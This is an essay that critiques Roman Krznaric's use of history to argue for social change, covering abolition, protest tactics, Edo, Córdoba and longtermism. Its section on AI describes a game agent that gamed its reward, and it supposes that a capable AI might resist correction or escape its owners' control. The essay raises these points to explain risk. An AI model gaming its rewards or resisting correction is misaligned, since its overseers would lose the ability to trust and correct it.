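| British abolition, 1833 | Rural riots and pressure for a wider franchise | Jamaican rebels and British abolitionists | Racial equality | Parliament abolished slavery |
| Finnish women's suffrage, 1906 | General strike against Russian imperialism | League of Working Women, with over 200 protests | Women's rights | Women won the right to vote and stand for office |
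| Berlin, 1989 | Turmoil in the East German government | Mass protests | Democratic freedom | The Wall fell |
| Financial crash, 2008 | Collapse of banks | Occupy | Missing, according to Krznaric | Governments rescued the banks and the system survived |
| Vietnam War, late 1960s | The war itself | US peace activists | Krznaric names none | Public opinion shifted but the war continued |

The dates do not support his reading of 2008. Congress approved the American bank rescue in October 2008, and Occupy Wall Street began in September 2011, so the movement was also missing when the decisions were made. *Movements Prepare for the Crisis. Money Prepares for the Response*, a friendly critique by kasperbenjamin on Substack, adds that Occupy had plenty of ideas. The anthropologist David Graeber had just published a history of debt and wanted to cancel debts that people could not pay, and others proposed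 public banking and a tax on financial transactions.

The same critic thinks Krznaric has left out power. Hungary in 1956 and Prague in 1968 had a crisis, a movement and democratic ideas, but Soviet tanks crushed both movements. In 1989 Gorbachev chose not to send in the tanks. Finland also fits this account, since the Tsar gave way in 1905 when a lost war with Japan and a revolution at home had weakened him. Denmark and Germany suffered the same depression, but on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, Danish workers' and farmers' parties negotiated the bargain that founded a welfare state. The critic attributes the difference to who was better organised.

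Krznaric concedes part of this. He explains Vietnam by saying the power of the existing system is sometimes too entrenched, and he acknowledges that the Depression helped fascists as well as social democrats. He also accepts that individual leaders matter, and that responses to different crises can conflict, as when French drivers rebelled against a carbon tax on fuel in 2018. These caveats are honest, but together they make the model very hard to refute, because he can attribute a lack of change to the strength of the system and the wrong change to a crisis that went in another direction.

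It is also hard to judge beforehand whether ideas are strong enough. Krznaric thinks the bankers would be less likely to get away with it today, because doughnut economics, degrowth and modern monetary theory are better known. (His partner, Kate Raworth, developed doughnut economics, which aims to meet everyone's needs within ecological limits.) But the pandemic was a rough test of all three, and governments suspended normal economic rules for a year or more, then mostly went back to them. Democratic freedom was a familiar idea in East Germany long before 1989, so the idea alone cannot explain why the Wall fell that year.

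"Most likely" is a claim about frequency. Testing it would require listing crises regardless of how they ended, then counting how many led to change. Of the four cases in which Krznaric finds all three ingredients, three succeeded. The proportion drops to three out of seven if the list includes Hungary, Prague and Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed a democracy movement five months before the Wall fell. A longer list might raise it again. The list should also include reforms that needed no upheaval, such as women's suffrage in New Zealand, which campaigners won in 1893 largely with petitions.

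The triangle is more useful as advice, and the advice would be sensible even if the model were wrong. In *How big crisis has to be to provoke radical social change*, an American radio interview from July 2024, Krznaric told Chang that progressive movements need their organisation and ideas ready before the crisis arrives.

### Who ended British slavery?

The abolition of slavery is Krznaric's most important case, and he returned to it in October 2024 in his second TED talk, *Lessons From History for a Better Future*. He says British reformers lobbied and published pamphlets in the 1820s to little effect. Then in 1831 more than 20,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose up and set fire to over 200 plantations. Colonial forces crushed the revolt, but the British establishment panicked at the prospect of losing the colony, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. He argues that abolition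 might have taken decades longer without the revolt.

Krznaric's figure for the number of rebels is cautious, since Baker (2024) gives around 60,000 in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, an article for the History of Parliament. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* reports that 226 properties were damaged and that Parliament appointed a committee on abolition a week after the rebels' leader, Samuel Sharpe, was hanged. The economic historian J. R. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, agrees with Krznaric that Parliament acted because of the revolt and to prevent another.

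Ward's account gives less support to the contrast between timid reformers and effective rebels. By 1830–31, the British campaigners had lost patience with gradualism and were demanding immediate emancipation. News of this reached Jamaica and gave enslaved people the impression that freedom was theirs to take, so the campaigners helped to set off the revolt. The revolt may have helped the campaigners too, by changing public opinion as well as by frightening Parliament. Haigh's (2020) thesis examines how the treatment of missionaries after the revolt influenced the British public.

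Parliament had also changed. Baker dates the first real prospect of abolition to the Whig government of November 1830, a year before the revolt. The Reform Act of 1832 then removed most of the "rotten boroughs", tiny constituencies where planters had placed their allies, and the next election brought in over 200 MPs who had pledged to support immediate abolition. Krznaric can attribute some of this to disruption too, since in his book he credits the Captain Swing riots of English farm workers with helping bring about the Reform Act.

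The most direct attempt to measure the revolt's effect is an unfinished working paper, *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024). It compares MPs from 192 borough constituencies. Those with more constituents who owned slaves in rebellious colonies were more likely to vote for abolition, with an estimated effect of 37 to 43 votes. Leon-Ablan attributes this to the financial effects of revolts. After a revolt, Jamaica's government spent more on security, and exports and slave prices fell, so owners who expected compensation became more willing to give up their slaves.

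Parliament granted the slave owners £20 million in compensation, which according to Baker was 40% of government spending in 1833. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most adults had to keep working for them unpaid as "apprentices" until 1838. Krznaric mentions neither fact in the Aeon essay or the TED talk, though he acknowledged both on TEDxLondon's podcast in early 2025.

The compensation paid to slave owners matters for the lesson Krznaric draws. If Leon-Ablan is right, the rebels made slaves a worse investment, and Parliament then bought the investors out. Resident Judge has the "distasteful thought" that governments may have to buy out fossil fuel companies too. Germany has already begun compensating such companies, with €4.35 billion for two that are closing their lignite power stations.

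Krznaric first noticed the parallel at a TED conference in Edinburgh, where the head of Shell said the company could not leave oil and gas too quickly because jobs and customers depended on them. Plantation owners had said much the same about slavery. The arguments are similar, but the oil executive's is stronger because Britain could buy its sugar elsewhere, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy.

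### In defence of blocking roads

Krznaric uses the examples of Jamaica, the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement to defend Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British groups whose members have blocked roads to demand climate action. He complains in the TED talk that schoolbooks celebrate Emmeline Pankhurst and Martin Luther King while the police treat their successors as criminals. He says he prefers old libraries, but he has lain in the road outside Parliament with his teenage daughter and "can't think of a better way to be a good ancestor".

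The Jamaican rebels destroyed their owners' property, while protesters who sit down in a road mostly delay commuters. For these protests, Krznaric relies instead on the "radical flank effect", in which a radical group makes moderates look reasonable by comparison. There is some evidence for this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the British public around the time of a Just Stop Oil blockade of the M25 motorway in 2022, and found that people who became more aware of the group also became slightly more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth.

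His favourite historical example is weaker. He told TEDxLondon that Malcolm X and the Black Panthers made King's movement more acceptable, but the Panthers formed in October 1966, after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that violent protests in 1968 drove white voters towards the Republicans, probably in large enough numbers to elect Richard Nixon. Krznaric is defending non-violent groups, and Wasow's results for non-violent protest are much more encouraging, but they support King's approach rather than that of his radical flank.

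Krznaric also overstates two recent successes in the interview with Chang. He says that investors have withdrawn over $40 trillion from fossil fuels, but that sum is the total wealth of the institutions that have promised to divest, most of which was never in fossil fuels. He also says that road blockades forced the Dutch government to declare an end to fossil fuel subsidies. In fact, after a few weeks of blockades, the protesters won a vote in parliament in October 2023 asking the government to work out how it might phase the subsidies out.

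### Edo and Córdoba

The TED talk opens in Edo, now Tokyo, around 1750. Over a million people lived there and threw almost nothing away. A worn kimono became pyjamas, then nappies, then cleaning cloths, and finally fuel. Traders collected candle drippings to make new candles and paid householders for their excrement, which they sold to farmers. Krznaric gave the talk in a patchwork jacket over a hundred years old. He concluded that we should phase out ordinary smartphones in favour of modular ones with recycled materials and replaceable batteries.

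Krznaric attributes Edo's habits to a "deep culture of sustainability", but also explains that Japan traded little with the outside world and was short of wood and cotton. The shortages probably influenced those habits more than the culture did. People mend things when cloth is expensive and labour is cheap, and stop when the prices reverse. A government that wanted a modern Edo would do well to start by taxing raw materials. Krznaric admits that the society was feudal and patriarchal, but he doesn't mention that hereditary military rulers imposed the strict timber rationing he admires, which Martin Rees could have cited in his argument for a despot.

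His second destination is Córdoba around the year 1000, when it was the capital of Islamic Spain and, by his figures, home to nearly half a million people. Muslims, Christians and Jews traded in the same markets, used the same baths and played chess together. He describes Samuel ha-Nagid, a Jewish poet who became chief minister to the Muslim ruler of Granada. He omits that a mob killed Samuel's son and successor in 1066 and massacred much of Granada's Jewish population.

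Krznaric knows that historians disagree about this period. He told Roell, in *The best books on The Lessons of History*, that some consider the harmony "a bit of a sham", but that the evidence of daily life suggests otherwise. He claims only relative tolerance, which is fair by the standards of medieval Europe. He explains this tolerance by the way cities mix people together, and cites a study of 29 countries in which tolerance rises with the size of the city, though tolerant people may simply prefer to live in cities. On the podcast he also invoked the "contact hypothesis" from psychology, according to which mixing reduces prejudice when people meet as relative equals. But people in Córdoba did not meet as relative equals, since Christians and Jews paid a special tax for the right to worship.

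### Systematic cherry-picking

Krznaric ends the talk by calling for "temporal intelligence", the ability to think on several time horizons, backwards as well as forwards. He wants schools to teach applied history and governments to set up "backsight units" that study how past policies turned out.

Historians have politely questioned Krznaric's use of the past. In *Does History Have Lessons for the Future?*, McPhee praises the breadth of his research but finds many of the examples "highly selective". He objects that Krznaric credits Finland's equality entirely to women's political participation, ignoring its forests and minerals, and that he leaves out citizens' assemblies that reached the "wrong" conclusions. Roell put the views of harsher sceptics to Krznaric, including those of the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who holds that history has no lessons at all. The French army, for example, studied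 military history closely after 1870 but was still surprised by later invasions.

Krznaric answers that all researchers, including economists, are selective, and that he is at least open about it. He calls his method "systematic cherry picking". He began with ten present-day challenges from the academic literature on existential risk and the collapse of civilisations, then looked for relevant episodes from the past thousand years, preferring inspiring ones in which change came from below. He responds to the complaint that history never repeats itself by saying that social scientists find patterns without claiming universal laws. His example is Elinor Ostrom, who identified eight principles common to communities that successfully share water, forests or fisheries.

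The method suits some of Krznaric's conclusions better than others. A single inspiring case is enough to show that something can be done. Edo, whatever its faults, proves that a city of a million people can reuse nearly everything. But his collection of inspiring cases can't show what usually works, because he has left out the failures. Ostrom also studied fisheries and irrigation schemes that had broken down, and checked which of her principles they lacked. A government backsight unit would have to study failures too.

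### Radical hope

Krznaric tells the TED audience that humanity is on a path to "ecological and technological self-termination", and he is not an optimist. In the Aeon essay he defines optimism as the belief that everything will be fine despite the evidence, and contrasts it with "radical hope", which means acting on one's values even though the chances of success may be slim. On the podcast he illustrates radical hope with the people who campaigned for Indian independence, who acted "as if" they could win.

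If this hope rests on values, it probably still draws on a thousand years of evidence because people need to believe that success is possible, though not that it is probable. A few good precedents are enough for that, but they don't convince everyone. Resident Judge, who read the book in March 2025, wanted to share his hope but noticed how many of its examples come from societies that no longer exist.

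In 2024 Krznaric also presented his examples at Hay Festival, Greenbelt, the Wilderness festival and the RSA, which released his lecture as *History for tomorrow* (2024). In it he proposes taming social media by reviving the coffee houses of Georgian London, where strangers argued about politics at shared tables. He told Roell that ten conversations a day between strangers in each of Britain's 30,000 coffee shops would add up to 100 million a year. That is fewer than two a year per inhabitant, which seems unlikely to affect social media companies much.

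Since then he has developed the advice more than the model. Fontes's *Movimentos disruptivos como resposta à crise climática* (2025), an interview for the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, reports that he urged philanthropists to fund disruptive movements, as the film director Adam McKay has done. This partly answers the objection about power, since money and staff are much of what the other side has. In January 2026 he told the DLD conference in Munich that our greatest untapped resource is history, not technology.

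## Technology, artificial intelligence and longtermism in his public work

Krznaric warned his TED audience of "ecological and technological self-termination", but he says far more about the ecology than about the technology. The BBC essay of 2019 lists "technological risk" among the things we dump on the future. *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?*, from October 2020, is a little more specific. It dates the danger from 16 July 1945, when the first nuclear test made humanity capable of destroying its own future, and adds that more risks are approaching, "from nanotechnology to AI-controlled lethal autonomous weapons". Krznaric gave Henderson a list that included threats from artificial intelligence along with the climate, pandemics and inequality, and the Aeon essay of 2024 includes AI in a similar list. None of these pieces explains how AI would do the damage.

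By contrast, Krznaric discusses the causes of climate change, who is to blame for it, its historical parallels and possible remedies. None of the three main stories in his 2024 TED talk is about a dangerous technology. That year he also gave an interview of more than an hour and a half on the American podcast The Great Simplification. The episode's detailed notes mention AI only in a link to an episode with another guest.

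Krznaric more often complains that people expect technology to save them. In the TED talk, he criticises politicians for "hoping that new technologies will come to our civilizational rescue", and RNZ's *How you can use the past to navigate the present* (2024) reports the same view. This view is in some tension with his warnings, since a technology powerful enough to end a civilisation might also be able to solve some of its problems.

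### Escape, split and fix

Krznaric discussed technology at greater length on the FUTURES Podcast in 2020, when the host, Luke Robert Mason, asked him about three terms from *The Good Ancestor*. He said he had tried hard to see technology as a neutral tool, but had become sceptical about some technologies.

"Techno-escape" is the hope that humanity will survive by settling other planets. Krznaric agrees with Martin Rees that we should solve our problems on Earth first, as a mountaineer puts the base camp in order before attempting the summit. He likes Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which colonists travel for generations to another world and then decide to come home, though a novel isn't evidence that such a voyage would fail. A settlement on Mars would be poor insurance against disaster on Earth for a long time, because the settlers would depend on supplies from Earth, and even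 a badly damaged Earth would have the air and water that Mars lacks. This weakens the objection supporters of a settlement could make, that it needs to be in place before a disaster happens.

"Techno-split" is a possible future in which some people become a new kind of human by greatly extending their lives, putting chips in their brains or uploading their minds. Krznaric shares the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that the rich would do this first and then treat everyone else as colonists treated their subjects. He is not certain of this, and half expects that enhanced people would still fall in love and get anxious, and so be recognisable as "we". He objects mainly to unequal access, so cheap enhancement for everyone would address much of his objection.

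He also told Mason that many of these developments were "pretty much inevitable". In a February 2026 interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, *It is very difficult to build collective movements without direct, face-to-face contact* (2026), he called "inevitable" one of the most dangerous words in politics. The later view is better, because many countries forbid doctors to edit the genes of embryos that will become children, and similar laws can slow or stop other enhancements too.

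A "techno-fix" means carrying on as we are and relying on inventions to repair the damage. Krznaric's example is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to cool the planet. He says that we have no second Earth to test it on, and that a failed attempt might stop the Asian monsoon and kill billions of people. He invokes the precautionary principle and prefers an economic revolution in which countries give up their addiction to growth.

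Worrying about the monsoon is reasonable, since large volcanic eruptions, which cool the Earth in a similar way to some of these schemes, have reduced rainfall. But a world economy without growth is also untested and would also affect billions of people, so precaution alone can't decide between the two. Krznaric also admires Ørsted, whose achievement was to replace one technology with another.

Mason pointed out that transhumanists and ecologists both want humanity to have a long future and disagree mainly about how to achieve it. Krznaric counts both as time rebels, but he judges long-term thinking by its goal. His example of a bad goal is keeping power in one family for generations, as in North Korea. He says he will be the first to try sending his brain into space once humanity lives within the limits of one planet.

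That makes his disagreement with the transhumanists largely about timing. His argument is a fair answer to someone who wants to spend a fortune on Mars, but a less fair one to a biologist who studies ageing, whose laboratory uses very few of the planet's resources and who could support every ecological limit Krznaric wants.

### The East India Company and the AI company

On his website, Krznaric asks in connection with *History for Tomorrow* how understanding the origins of capitalism might help us bring AI under control. RSA's *Can our shared history inspire solutions to the most urgent challenges* advertises his 2024 lecture as answering this question, and his Spanish publisher, Capitán Swing, repeats it in the press dossier *Historia para el mañana*. Resident Judge summarises the chapter in which he answers it, "Keeping the Machines Under Control".

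Krznaric begins with the Dutch East India Company and John Law, the Scottish financier whose schemes collapsed in France in 1720. He then argues that financial capitalism and AI are alike because both are human creations without feelings or awareness, and both develop into a vast, complex "supersystem" in which trouble in one part can spread to the others. The troubles he has in mind for AI are fake information, mass unemployment and military uses. He looks for a remedy in early forms of shared ownership, the co-operative movement and mutual aid societies, though he admits that the AI industry's pattern of ownership will be hard to break. He had told Mason much the same in 2020, when he endorsed the writer Douglas Rushkoff's idea of splitting up the big technology companies or putting them under community or public ownership.

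The comparison between AI and the Dutch East India Company is sound on incentives. The company sold shares to the public from 1602, so an investor in Amsterdam could profit from its conquest of the Banda Islands in 1621 without seeing its soldiers kill or drive out most of the inhabitants for nutmeg. AI can likewise let some people profit while others bear the risk. Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025) agrees that the objectives of AI systems reflect the priorities of those who control them. It cites an algorithm that denied thousands of black applicants fair mortgage approvals in 2019, and calls this a design choice, not a glitch.

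The comparison also helps explain contagion. People bought shares in Law's company with notes issued by his bank, so when the shares fell, the currency fell with them. Many businesses now build products on the same few AI models, so a fault in one can appear in thousands of places at once.

The history gives less support to the remedy. The Dutch East India Company had been gone for 45 years when the Rochdale Pioneers, who founded the modern co-operative movement, opened their shop in 1844. Governments dealt with the great trading companies. The Dutch state took over the Dutch company's debts and possessions, and the British Parliament regulated the British East India Company for decades before taking India from it in 1858. According to Common Dreams, William Dalrymple, a historian of the British company, sees similar unchecked power in today's technology firms. He thinks governments still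 have the instruments to break up these firms but lack "the political nerve to use them".

*Cooperative AI?* favours co-operatives but acknowledges that many began as challenges to capitalism and ended up adopting its logic or becoming irrelevant. *Why We Fear AI* suggests a reason in its argument that the directors of an oil company are not really free to want anything except profit, because markets and share prices constrain them. A co-operative has no share price, but it would still have to compete with companies that have one, and it would find it harder to raise money. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a profit-making arm four years later because it needed billions of dollars for computing.

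### Goals that nobody chose

Shared ownership would change who instructs an AI system and who benefits from it, but it would not ensure that the system follows its instructions. Many AI researchers worry that a system may learn a goal none of its makers intended, because training rewards behaviour that scores well, which is not always the behaviour they wanted. In 2016 OpenAI, then still a non-profit, trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The profit motive played no part in this, and a co-operative using the same reward would have got the same result.

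That was harmless in a game, but a more capable system with an unintended goal might resist correction. Jacobin dismisses the fear of a "Terminator-style robot uprising" and says the danger comes from the capitalists. Krznaric's comparison comes slightly closer to the problem, since a company can also pursue profit in ways that none of its employees would choose. Being non-sentient doesn't make either one safe, because the boat had a goal without feeling anything. But a company is made of people, who can leak documents or go on strike, and courts can seize its assets. There might be no similar way to stop an AI system that had escaped its owners' control. Ownership still matters indirectly, because a firm racing its rivals has reason to cut its safety tests short.

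Krznaric's recent remarks on AI concern wealth and work more than losing control of the technology. In *How to fix the future*, Harrison and Grünewald (2025) introduced him to their podcast audience by promising lessons for "the battle to control artificial intelligence" and mentioning "job-killing" AI. In the Ara interview, he said that we can't wait for AI to fix inequality. He argued that AI may create wealth, but those who accumulate it "certainly won't" share it fairly voluntarily. Asked whom from the past he would consult, he chose nineteenth-century trade unions, whose members risked prison and sometimes death.

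Krznaric acknowledges that unions were strongest when people worked side by side in a factory or a mine, which delivery drivers do not. AI adds a worse difficulty, because strikes work when the employer needs the strikers, and the more of their work AI can do, the less a strike costs the employer. To win a share of the wealth from AI, unions will probably have to act while companies still need most of their members.

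### Krznaric and the longtermists

Krznaric's books are often grouped with those of the longtermists, philosophers and activists who consider improving the very long-term future a key moral priority. In *On Being a Good Ancestor*, Christman (2022) reviewed *The Good Ancestor* together with *What We Owe the Future* by William MacAskill, the movement's best-known advocate. But *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) warns against confusing longtermism with long-term thinking, because longtermism goes well beyond the complaint that society is short-sighted. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* distinguishes a moderate version, in which the long-run future is *a* key priority, from a radical one, in which it is *the* key priority.

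On the FUTURES Podcast, Krznaric used "long-termism" to mean long-term thinking in general. He does not address the arguments of MacAskill or of Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), in his main essays and talks, so readers have to infer most of his differences with them from what he says about other subjects.

Krznaric and MacAskill hardly differ on the moral standing of future people. Krznaric proposes a golden rule for generations, that we should treat later people as we would want earlier people to have treated us. MacAskill asks his readers to imagine experiencing the whole of humanity's future, and *Prospect* describes his morality as a matter of empathy, of putting ourselves in everyone's shoes. Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor* grew from a very similar question about empathy.

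Krznaric uses his figure of nearly seven trillion future people to show the scale of an injustice, whereas longtermists often multiply such figures by probabilities. If seven trillion people are still to come, an action that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would save seven million lives on average, more than almost any charity can hope to save. Krznaric never draws this conclusion, and a longtermist could fairly ask why not. He could answer that the number shows how many people we may wrong, but doesn't justify neglecting a hungry child today to make extinction very slightly less likely.

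*Article on polarisation against longtermism*, a reply to left-wing critics, argues that people can care about future generations without being utilitarians or accepting the "total view", on which a world with more happy people is better, other things being equal. A catastrophe that ended humanity would also kill everyone alive now, including Krznaric's twins, so his own reasons should be enough to make him worry about extinction.

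Like Krznaric, Ord dates the start of our age of danger to the nuclear test of July 1945. But Ord estimates a one in ten chance that AI out of human control will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He puts the chance that climate change will do so at one in a thousand. In his talks, Krznaric gives climate change more weight than AI. Ord's figures are personal judgements, and they don't measure suffering in general. Climate change could ruin hundreds of millions of lives without coming near to ending humanity, and Krznaric considers that enough to make it a priority. He is also more interested in the fall of civilisations, and cites Luke Kemp's finding that 90 ancient ones lasted 336 years on average. For a longtermist, a collapse from which people recover is a far smaller loss than extinction. Even so, if Ord is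 right to within a factor of ten, AI deserves much more attention than Krznaric gives it by listing it among other risks.

Neither Krznaric nor Ord regards other planets as a quick route to safety. Ord's reason is that war, disease and tyranny could spread between them. But he thinks settling them could eventually give humanity a vastly larger future, whereas Krznaric treats it as an optional extra once humanity has learned to live within Earth's ecological limits.

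The underlying dispute is about growth. Krznaric says that nothing grows for ever, and *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* objects to MacAskill's principle that "more of a good thing is better" and likens it to the attitude of a consumer society. MacAskill argues in his book that stagnation is also dangerous, because a society that stops inventing after acquiring terrible weapons may never develop the means to protect itself. Krznaric mainly wants people to use fewer materials, so he could accept this argument and still support research into vaccines or AI safety.

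Krznaric looks to social movements and citizens chosen by lot to take action. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, which has relied more on researchers and donors. Current Affairs mentions the effective altruists' advice to take a well-paid job and give away part of the salary. A longtermist could point out that an assembly of citizens can't design a safe AI system, and that social movements may be too slow if Ord's fears about AI are justified. Krznaric himself told Mason that struggles for human rights have always taken at least half a century.

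But experts have interests of their own. In the same conversation, Krznaric complained that former investment bankers made up more than half of the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates. Many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for the companies that sell it. They can estimate how likely a system is to go wrong, but that doesn't give them special authority to decide how much of the risk everyone else should bear. A citizens' assembly could reasonably consider that question.
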